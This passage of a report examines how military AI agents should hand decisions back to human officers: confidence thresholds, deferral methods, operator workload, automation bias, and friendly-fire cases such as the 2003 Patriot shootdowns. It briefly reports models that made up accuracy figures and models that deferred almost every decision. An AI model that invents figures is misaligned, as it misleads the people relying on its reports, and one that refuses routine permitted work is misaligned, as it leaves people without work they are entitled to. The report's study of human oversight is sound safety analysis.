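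*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a constant bias in the agent's confidence, in either direction, raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If an agent always overstates its confidence by 20 points, a threshold of 85 per cent is really a threshold of 65. The bias may also differ between kinds of answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If decoys have inflated the agent's confidence in "troop carrier" but not in "truck", testers could require 95 per cent for the first and leave the second at 85.

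The same calculation applies to novelty alarms. Suppose the agent is right 95 per cent of the time inside its operating envelope and 50 per cent outside it. In the earlier example of a good detector in quiet conditions, only 15 per cent of alarms are real, so the agent is still right on about 88 per cent of the decisions that set off an alarm and should keep the ordinary ones. During an offensive, 82 per cent of alarms are real, so the agent is right on only 58 per cent and should hand the ordinary ones back. If an error costs 1,000, the agent should hand the decision back after an alarm even in quiet conditions.

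Language models left to choose their own thresholds for acting may choose very different ones. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models yes-or-no decisions, such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, together with the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. They then asked each model whether to act on its answer or pass the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini began to act more often than not at 53 per cent accuracy, and GPT-5-nano at 91 per cent. Two other models passed on decisions so often that their fitted thresholds were above 100 per cent.

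Some models made better choices when told how much worse an error was than a handback. If an error is four times as bad, a model should hand back any decision it has less than a 75 per cent chance of getting right. Given this ratio, GPT-5-mini made the correct choice in 76 per cent of cases, up from 65, and in 87 per cent when it also reasoned for longer. Another model, trained on worked calculations, chose almost perfectly, even on a kind of task it had not trained on. But when it wasn't given the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84 per cent because it made figures up.

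These were mostly small models, and larger ones may do better. Still, there is little reason to leave the arithmetic to the agent, because ordinary software can apply a threshold to a confidence figure. A change of model then won't silently change how cautious the headquarters is.

### Choosing a point on the error-coverage curve

A commander can't tell from a threshold how many decisions people will have to make, so testers plot the agent's error rate against its coverage, the share of decisions it keeps. They hand back the decisions the agent is least confident about first and measure the error rate among the rest. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the curve is flat, and handing back half the decisions doesn't change the error rate among the others.

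*Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports three points on such a curve. The model was right on 92.4 per cent of all lesions. After the most uncertain tenth were referred to a specialist, it was right on 95.1 per cent of the rest, and after a fifth were referred, on 98.2 per cent. The table applies the costs from the earlier example to 1,000 lesions and assumes the specialist is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Its last row shows a best case, in which the third hundred referrals include all the model's remaining errors.

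| Handed back | Model's errors | Specialist's errors | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76 | 0 | 7,600 |
| 10% | 44.1 | 10 | 5,910 |
| 20% | 14.4 | 20 | 4,440 |
| 30% (best case) | 0 | 30 | 4,500 |

As the model hands back more lesions, its accuracy on the rest keeps rising, but the total loss eventually stops falling. The loss is lowest when the model hands back somewhat less than 30 per cent of lesions. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a physics paper that draws on Chow, explains how to find that point. The slope of the curve at any point equals the threshold there, so testers should keep handing back lesions until the error rate in the next small batch falls to 15 per cent. In this test, the error rate was about 32 per cent in the first hundred lesions and 30 per cent in the second, but could be at most 14 per cent across the third.

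That conclusion depends heavily on the specialist's accuracy. The experiment was a simulation in which no dermatologist judged the referred lesions, and lesions that are hard for a model to classify may also be hard for people. If specialists got 25 per cent of the referred lesions wrong, each referral would cost 30, and the second hundred would no longer quite be worth referring. The best handback rate would drop to about 10 per cent without any change in the model.

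Testers comparing two agents need the whole curve, because one may make fewer errors at 95 per cent coverage and the other at 70. The useful comparison is at a coverage that leaves staff no more cases than they can handle. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that the test data has to include the kinds of case the system should decline, whether ambiguous or new. A curve drawn only from clear-weather exercises could greatly understate the agent's errors in fog.

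Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system declines at each threshold, without checking its answers. This would help a headquarters, which often never learns the right answer, but it works only while the system's probabilities are accurate.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule above uses one reliability figure for the person, but a person's reliability varies by task. Suppose an agent is 80 per cent reliable both at identifying vehicles on thermal film and at estimating a convoy's fuel use. The sergeant on watch is right 97 per cent of the time about vehicles and 60 per cent about fuel. With the same costs as before, the threshold is 92 per cent for vehicles and 55 per cent for fuel, so the agent, with 80 per cent confidence on both, should hand back the vehicle question and keep the fuel question.

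Learning-to-defer methods estimate these differences from data. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) pairs a classifier, which gives answers, with a "rejector", which sends a case to the person when the person is more likely to be right. Testers can add a penalty for asking the person. Training the two parts together lets the classifier specialize in cases that the person finds difficult.

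On a set of small photographs, with a simulated person who made mistakes at the same rate as real annotators, the combined system was right 96.3 per cent of the time. The person alone would have scored 95.2 per cent, and a simpler method that compared separate confidence estimates scored 95.1 per cent. The gain was small and required the person to judge nearly half the photographs. Mozannar and Sontag also improved on simpler methods with chest X-rays, but the radiologists there were simulated, and the researchers chose their error rates.

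Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, used the recorded decisions of real clinicians. Their system, CoDoC, uses the confidence score from an existing diagnostic AI to choose between the AI's answer and the normal clinical process, without retraining the AI. In a test on past British mammograms, it cut false alarms by 25 per cent compared with the standard double reading, found as many cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. On tuberculosis X-rays, CoDoC outperformed both the AI and the clinicians for three of five commercial AI systems. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on confidence scores could have helped significantly with the other two.

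*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), a more recent study, found that classic learning to defer was no more accurate than the AI alone. Both were right 92.0 per cent of the time on 324 chest X-rays that several radiologists had read with and without AI help. Adding a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's advice, raised accuracy to 97.5 per cent, and the system passed 38 per cent of cases to a radiologist. The set was small, and the researchers had to pool the radiologists into one imaginary reader because different people had read different images.

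A rejector given only the name of the disease in question did as well as any that also received the image or the AI's output. If that holds elsewhere, a headquarters may get much of the benefit from a simple table showing, for each type of question, whether the agent, the person or the person with advice did best in trials.

A command post would have trouble collecting the data for a more elaborate rule. CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true answer for each case, and the British version learned from 12,169 cases, of which 243 were cancers. The screening programme had already recorded its readers' decisions and followed the women for 39 months. A command post would need officers to make thousands of decisions without the agent's help, in exercises where testers know the true answers, and many of those officers would have moved to other jobs before the system was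 ready.

Later methods need fewer human decisions to learn from. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that models a whole team from only one person's decision on each case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. With nine simulated fraud analysts, this cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 per cent. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method for new team members that works from a small sample of decisions.

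Alves and colleagues also warn against training the classifier and rejector together. The classifier then becomes worst at the cases meant for people, which is dangerous if those people are absent, as they would be at a headquarters that has taken casualties or lost its link to the analysts.

### Operator capacity

An agent that makes 200 decisions an hour and hands back 12 per cent of them gives people 24 decisions an hour. At four minutes each, these need 96 minutes of work, which keeps two operators busy 80 per cent of the time before any surge. If the handback rate rises to 15 per cent, the operators have no spare time.

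Queues become long well before that point. The waits in the table are long-run averages from a standard queueing model in which handbacks arrive at random and handling times vary around four minutes.

| Handback rate | Operators | Time occupied | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 67% | 3 minutes |
| 12% | 2 | 80% | 7 minutes |
| 14% | 2 | 93% | 27 minutes |
| 12% | 3 | 53% | Under 1 minute |

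Waiting adds to the cost of a handover and so lowers the threshold. If each minute adds 1, a seven-minute queue lowers it from 85 to 78 per cent. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best threshold for each queue length, counting the delay that each new handback causes for later ones. In tests with mathematics and medical questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when experts cleared each case before the next arrived, but became essential when they fell behind. The model assumes that experts are always right, so it leaves out the mistakes that overworked people make.

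*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how human performance changes with the number of cases a person has handled, and sets upper and lower limits on workload. But that number only goes up, so the model doesn't include any recovery during a quiet hour. For a 12-hour watch, testers would also have to measure how performance changes with rest.

Lowering the threshold in a surge is sensible, but the agent then keeps more doubtful decisions when conditions are worst. The total loss still rises, though by less than it would with a fixed threshold and a growing queue. Commanders should be able to see when the threshold has dropped, because they may prefer to add an operator or postpone minor tasks.

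Handbacks also supply much of the evidence about whether the agent's confidence is accurate. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes platforms where people review only the posts an algorithm sends them, and where a backlog delays what the algorithm learns from their reviews. If an agent becomes overconfident about some kind of case, it stops handing those cases back, and nobody discovers the error. Saketos and colleagues counter this by assuming low accuracy until people have reviewed enough cases of each kind.

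A headquarters could also check a random sample of the decisions the agent keeps. Checking 2 per cent of the other 176 decisions would take about 14 minutes an hour. That would raise the two operators' occupied time from 80 to about 92 per cent, so even a small audit may need a third person.

### Why handbacks arrive together

If each of the 200 decisions an hour had an independent 12 per cent chance of being handed back, operators would receive 40 or more in fewer than one hour in 1,000. But real handbacks often share a cause. Jamming can blur every track in a sector at once, and fog affects every camera. If half the decisions are handed back, handling them takes 400 operator-minutes an hour, more than six people can supply.

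A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a surge of this kind for Waymo's driverless taxis. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that the spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that contributed to congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the staff were also harder to reach because the outage had knocked out cellular networks.

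Some stalled cars blocked others, so the order in which staff answered could matter. That order is hard to manage if remote assistance treats each car as independent, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, Stanford's centre for internet law. In a headquarters, ten handbacks about ten vehicles may all depend on whether one radar is working. Software should group them so that an officer can answer that question once.

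Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about the outage so they could proceed more decisively. This reduces requests, but it is an improvement only if the information makes the cars' decisions better. During the outage the company also paused the service and told its cars to pull over, which is a fallback state. An army can't always pause, but it can size its staff for the surge and test the handback rule with every sensor degraded at once instead of one at a time.

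### Decisions reserved for people

Some decisions should go to a person even if the agent is 99 per cent confident. A rule that leaves each decision with whoever is more likely to be right, after allowing for delay, can't ensure this, so reserving a decision needs a separate reason. The law or the rules of engagement may require a particular officer's approval. The decision may also be outside the authority that the commander has delegated, as with taking an aircraft from a neighbouring unit.

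Irreversible decisions are a less clear case, since the cost rule can already give them a high L. But testers have seen so few of the gravest errors that the estimate of L and the confidence figure are least reliable for them. A commander who reserves strikes for a person accepts some delay and perhaps some extra mistakes in exchange for protection against errors in those estimates, and also makes somebody responsible for the choice. The Department of War has promised that Agent Network won't select or strike targets autonomously, which reserves decisions of this kind for people.

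The list of reserved decisions should be kept in software outside the agent. Like the operating envelope, it should cover orders based on their effect as well as their type. Testers should look for sequences of permitted steps that lead to a result the agent is not permitted to bring about. For example, an agent that redirects three drones and a patrol, each within its authority, may leave the commander with only one workable option.

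Reserved decisions take up people's time even when there are no doubtful cases. Ten an hour at six minutes each would add 60 operator-minutes to the 96 in the example, which is more than two people can do in an hour. A staff that reserves too many decisions may end up approving them without reading them, so a short list of reserved decisions is probably safer than a long one.

### Asking for less than the whole decision

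An agent often doesn't need to hand back a whole decision. Waymo's cars, for example, ask for a confirmation and then carry on driving. A planning agent could ask "Is the northern bridge open to heavy vehicles?" and finish the plan itself. Such a question is worth asking only if the answer could change the plan. Experiments with missing information suggest that agents are not yet good at noticing what they need to ask.

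An agent can also give an officer a shortlist, much like the sets of answers in conformal prediction. Ha (1997) calls this class-selective rejection. If the agent gives a vehicle a 55 per cent chance of being a troop carrier, 38 per cent of being a truck and 7 per cent of being a bus, it can ask the officer to choose between the first two.

This would cut the load from 96 operator-minutes to 60 if half of the 24 handbacks became one-minute questions. But the officer may pick from the list when the right answer isn't on it. In this example, the bus is the least likely answer and the one where a mistake would be worst, so the shortlist should take account of losses as well as probabilities, and always include "neither".

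Sometimes the agent should hand over the reports without its own answer. Sun and colleagues found that AI advice helped radiologists on some cases but not on others, so their system shows it selectively. An officer deciding between two conflicting sources may do better without seeing which one the agent selected.

### Who should receive the decision

The same rule can help to choose who receives the decision. Suppose the watch officer is right 90 per cent of the time with a delay loss of 5, and the brigade operations officer is right 95 per cent of the time with a delay loss of 12. When an error carries a loss of 100, the watch officer is the better choice, with an expected total loss of 15 against 17. When an error carries a loss of 300, the operations officer is better, at 27 against 35. Graver decisions therefore tend to go up the chain of command, but only if the senior officer is better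 at making them.

Some medical systems already route cases this way. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, the usual readers judged each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have, the case went to two or three senior readers, who saw the areas the AI had marked. This panel reviewed only these disagreements, so it spent its time on cases where a second look might change the outcome.

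In a headquarters, the person who knows the answer may not have the authority to act on it. An analyst with access to the original film can best judge whether two tracks are one convoy, but a dispute between two battalions over a drone has to go to a commander above both. The agent can send the factual question to the analyst first, then pass the answer and the remaining decision to the commander. If that commander may be out of contact, the staff should decide before the operation who can act instead.

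## Whether the operator can take over in time

An AI agent can hand a decision to the right officer but leave too little time to act on it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* cites five conditions for meaningful human control, from work for a NATO group. A person needs freedom of choice, a way to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. For a handback, this means the officer needs notice, an accurate picture of the situation, authority and time. The officer also needs skill, because someone who hasn't done the task by hand for a year may do it badly even when the other conditions are met.

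### One handback, second by second

Suppose an agent is tracking four vehicles that it has labelled as enemy trucks. They are two minutes away from a friendly patrol waiting in ambush when a thermal image suggests that one vehicle is a bus. The times in this example are invented.

| Second | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The thermal image becomes available | The agent never queries that camera |
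| 20 | The agent detects the conflict and alerts the watch officer | It tries to settle the conflict itself and alerts her at 80 seconds |
| 30 | She turns to the alert | After six false alarms this hour, she finishes her radio call first |
| 75 | She understands which vehicles are involved, what the patrol is about to do and which reports disagree | Her screen shows only the label "four trucks" |
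| 90 | She calls off the ambush | Only the operations officer may do that, and he is away from his desk |
| 115 | The patrol has the order | The radio channel is busy |
| 120 | The vehicles reach the patrol | |

The longest step is the 45 seconds she spends catching up on the situation. She lacks situation awareness, the human-factors term for knowing what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. An officer who had followed the convoy all along would need much less time, but then the agent would have saved her little work.

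If the whole sequence takes 115 seconds on average, five seconds less than the time available, and the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the order arrives late about 40 per cent of the time. The officer would need about 148 seconds to be on time in 95 per cent of cases. Testers should therefore report how often people finish before the deadline, not just their average time, and they should stop the clock when the patrol has the right order. If they stopped it when the officer clicked on the alert, they would record this handback as taking only ten seconds.

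Agents can shorten the time an operator has to take over. Richard and colleagues argue that delegation between agents speeds up activity, so a failure affects the operational picture sooner. The operator also has more to supervise and understands the system less well. They list supervision as an assumption that agents weaken but don't assess it, because that would take experiments with people. The Army War College wargame suggests how slow people can be, since its players needed half an hour to spot the flaw in the AI's plan.

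### What automation does to the person watching it

Researchers studied this problem long before language models. In a 1990s experiment, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, which then failed. Those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. The experimenters describe a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in less when they watch a machine choose than when they have to choose themselves. The amount of control people kept made a large difference.

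A later meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree if it does more of the work at some stage or takes on a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
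|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tends to help until it fails, and then tends to leave people worse off. These are averages over conflicting results. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. One of the two was Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), where people with more automation also reported a higher workload. The taus are based on which differences were statistically significant, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size in seconds or errors. Most of the participants were students.

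The trade-off was much steeper in the six experiments where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. One of these used a simulated C2 task. Tau rose to +0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, so it is weak support for the advice usually drawn from it, which is to automate the analysis but leave the choice of action to people.

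Jamieson and Skraaning doubt, more broadly, that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from experiments like these, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not only in degree. Their objection is a good reason to test the actual headquarters with the actual agent, but it gives no reason to expect that staff officers will be immune to the effects found in the experiments.

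In a laboratory study, *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found that professional controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but that their performance dropped significantly when the aid was imperfect. Their ratings of trust in the aid did not differ. A tester who asks officers whether they trust an agent may therefore learn little about how they will perform when it is wrong.

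Automation bias can lead an officer to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The second error is harder to prevent at handback, since nothing prompts the officer to look.

Driving research is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation on, and others didn't. Drivers who look away need time to look back and work out what the traffic is doing before they can take over, and this takes longer than putting a hand on the wheel.

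Operators lose skill more slowly than attention, and they may not notice the loss. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot air defence system. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators can lose basic proficiency as they get less hands-on experience, and that automation often increases the training they need, because they must know the system deeply to step in safely. Armies may be tempted to train crews less instead. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army cut both the training and the experience level of its Patriot crews.

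### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was descending to land, killing both airmen. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and its display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at it. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

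The crew did check the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power without any warning in the cockpit. But the computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for classifying missiles, so the crew were largely repeating its test. They had few other ways to check the track. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second IFF mode, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's relay, and they lacked the wider air picture that might have shown a friendly aircraft coming home.

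The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, which was far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired within the rules, in "perceived self-defense". Both conclusions can be right, because a crew can follow its procedure exactly and still miss a computer error that the procedure does little to reveal.

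After that loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries kept their launchers on standby. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so a launcher would fire once it was ready. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

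According to US Central Command's account, summarised in a news report in the AI Incident Database, a second battery also misidentified the jet as a missile, seconds after the first. That must have looked like confirmation to the people in charge. But two batteries running the same software can easily share an error, as can two AI models.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought there was enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His case is strong, because the safeguard depended on the director remembering, under pressure, that an order to prepare would act as an order to fire.

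The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and it called for more operator involvement and control. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones.

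The Army added oversight of firing decisions, and instructors began to teach crews how to query the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short, that soldiers moved on before they became proficient, and that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not go as planned.

### The USS *Gettysburg*

More human control doesn't help much if the humans misunderstand the situation. On 21 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s that were returning to their carrier, shooting one down and narrowly missing the other. People made the decision to fire, and an inquiry called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, 2025).

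The investigation described in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) found that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening and the IFF system had been failing for weeks, but the crew expected both to be working. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labeled "unknown".

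Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. That officer had received a clear warning, so a test that measured only whether the warning arrived would have recorded a success.

The case also shows a limit to the advice that machines should analyse and people should decide. In all three shootdowns the original error was misidentifying the object, and people working from a wrong picture will make the wrong decision even when they are free to choose. If an agent fuses the data, the officer needs some evidence about the picture that didn't come through the agent.

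### Helping the officer take over

Earlier warning is the most obvious remedy. In the ambush example, an alert ten seconds sooner would cut the chance of a late order from 40 per cent to about 23 per cent. A better display that saved 20 of the 45 seconds the operator spends rebuilding the picture would, alone, cut it to about 11 per cent. Both together would cut it to about 4 per cent. These figures depend on invented times, but a buyer can use the same method with measured times to decide which improvement is worth paying for.

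Warning sooner usually means warning on weaker evidence, so false alarms increase. A two-stage warning would make them less disruptive. The agent could first mark a decision as one it may hand back, which requires a glance from the officer, and interrupt her only if the doubt persists.

When the decision does come, she needs a short statement that separates what sensors reported from what the agent worked out:

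> Decision needed by 22:14: call off the ambush or let it go ahead?
>
> Known: four vehicles on the north road, filmed at 22:11. The patrol will fire when the vehicles reach the bridge.
>
> Inferred from route and spacing: all four are enemy trucks.
>
> Unresolved: the third vehicle looks like a bus in the thermal image. No other source has checked it.
>
> If nobody answers: the patrol holds fire.

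Armies already use something similar between people. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mostly at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe confirmation briefs, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and back briefs, in which they explain in detail how they will carry it out. Both let a commander catch a misunderstanding before anyone acts on it. The researchers link a friendly-fire attack on Marines at Nasiriyah in 2003 partly to units relying on the radio without briefing each other face to face. Support for these briefs comes from long practice, not from trials with AI agents. In a handback, the officer could restate the decision in one sentence, such as "patrol holds fire, drone checks the third vehicle", and software could compare that with the order she actually sends. This check would have caught the difference between preparing the launchers and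 firing them.

A longer explanation may do harm. A fluent argument for the agent's preferred answer could reassure an officer, much as tidy code reassured the AI reviewer in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. The statement above therefore gives reasons to doubt the label as well as reasons for it. Displaying the conflict may still not be enough. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that people can keep over-relying on a system even when evidence contradicts it. So testers should include handbacks where the agent's inference is wrong, and compare how often officers accept that inference with and without the explanation.

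Displays can also show how uncertain the agent is. In likelihood alerting, for example, the alarm indicates how probable the danger is, so an officer can treat "possible bus" differently from "almost certainly a bus". *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect alerts for aircraft on conflicting paths, says that the potential benefits need more research. Such a display can help only if the agent's confidence separates real dangers from false alarms well.

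Limits on the number of alarms address false-alarm fatigue, in which people who have answered many false alarms begin to respond slowly or not at all. A headquarters could cap interruptions at, say, six an hour and list the rest. But the decisions behind the listed alarms would still be doubtful. In Rovira and Parasuraman's experiment, controllers did slightly worse with an aid that missed conflicts than with one that raised false alarms, although the difference was marginal. It would be safer to merge alarms that share a cause and improve the detector before silencing any alarms.

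Manual practice is the remedy for lost skill. Hawley recommends hands-on training with "tough cases" that show crews when they can trust the system and when they need to look more closely. He warns that Patriot crews before 2003 qualified through rote drills, which made them as brittle as the software. Simulators help, but it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which people have to step in. A staff could also do the agent's work by hand for one watch in ten. This takes more labour, but it lets the headquarters keep track of how well its people can still do the work.

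Giving each officer fewer agents to watch shortens queues and leaves more time to follow each one, but it won't keep the officer alert through a night when nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the Patriot crew's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people who monitor automated systems to stay vigilant. If he is right, a handback that works only when the officer is already paying attention shouldn't count as a safeguard. Giving the officer a real part in the task, such as choosing which sensor to use next, may keep her better informed than asking her to watch more closely.

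### When nobody answers

The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping sets out how a car must hand control back to its driver. The car signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, and slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. This sequence is simple enough to test because it has a clear request, a fixed wait and a known end state.

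A stationary car is usually safer than one that nobody is controlling. A battle often has no equivalent of stopping, because the enemy keeps moving. The fallback state for each function therefore has a price:

| Function | Possible fallback state | What waiting may cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a strike | Withhold the recommendation and mark the target as unresolved | The target escapes |
| Steering a drone | Circle until fuel runs low, then return | The convoy drives out of view |
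| Moving supplies | Stop at the nearest protected place | The forward unit runs short, and parked trucks attract fire |
| Missile defence | Hold fire unless the track passes a stricter test | A missile gets through |

Taking over in time is hardest in missile defence. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two of which destroyed friendly aircraft. If every battery had held fire by default and nobody had overridden that default, three airmen would have lived and nine ballistic missiles would have gone unopposed. After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific permission. Hawley writes that this took Patriot out of the fight, because missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission. The restriction did no harm in that war only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

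A commander can compare the two defaults with a short calculation. Let r be the chance that a track is a real missile, A the loss if a missile gets through and B the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft. Firing by default has an expected loss of (1 − r)B and holding fire has one of rA, so firing is better when

r > B / (A + B)

If losing a friendly aircraft is three times as bad as letting a missile through, firing is better only when r exceeds 75 per cent. Nine of the 11 engagements were against real missiles, or 82 per cent, which would narrowly favour firing. That is a weak basis for a standing rule, since two more engagements of friendly aircraft would have brought the share below 70 per cent. The comparison also leaves out the stricter test in the table, which might have spared the Tornado with little loss of protection against missiles. The British inquiry thought the classification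 criteria should have been much tighter.

For most staff work the choice is easier, because the agent can pick a fallback that someone can reverse, such as having a drone circle until it can resume its search. A strike can't be reversed once it has landed. Before the operation, commanders should choose the fallback for each function and how long the agent waits. They should also tell neighbouring units what they have chosen, because those units may otherwise depend on a drone that has returned to base.

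Testers also need to check how the system leaves its fallback state. Patriot's standby mode kept the launchers from firing until someone ended it, and they then fired because they were still set to automatic. A late answer carries a similar risk. If the watch officer replies at 130 seconds, after the patrol has begun to withdraw, her order is based on outdated information. The software should show her what has changed and prompt her to decide again before it carries out the order.

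## Testing people, AI and handback together

A headquarters could have an accurate agent, well-trained officers and a safe fallback state, and still make worse decisions than the agent or the officers would make alone. Testing each part separately can't rule this out, because officers work differently when they have an agent, and the agent's errors may be the ones they are worst at catching.

### Why good separate results aren't enough

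In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. They scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the advice, which was still worse than the AI alone. The same researchers also had people classify birds in photographs, again with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the advice, which was better than either alone. Testing only the AI would not have shown that adding people would lower accuracy in the first task and raise it in the second.

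Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) discuss this experiment in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair did 0.46 better than people alone when people were the stronger side, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

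This is awkward for a military buyer, because an agent that clearly outperforms the staff is in the group where adding a person has tended to lower the average score.

Newer AI hasn't removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents in *AutoAnalysis* to search for and summarise experiments with generative AI, and found 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to what any particular headquarters would see.

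Little of this evidence is about handback. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, which is too few to judge that arrangement. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work got better results. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparison was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain the result.

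A military simulation also found that the way people and AI share a task affects the results. In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025), a drone scans roads for mines, a human or an AI decides whether each road is clear, and a vehicle drives the chosen route. Mixed teams' results didn't reliably fall between those of humans alone and AI alone. Changing only the human's role changed the outcome significantly, even though the AI's technical performance stayed the same. Enlarging the map also changed the outcome significantly. The simulated humans followed simple rules, such as trusting the AI a little more after each right answer and much less after hitting a mine, so the simulation shows that such effects can occur but not how large they are with real soldiers.

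### The Pentagon's call for team tests

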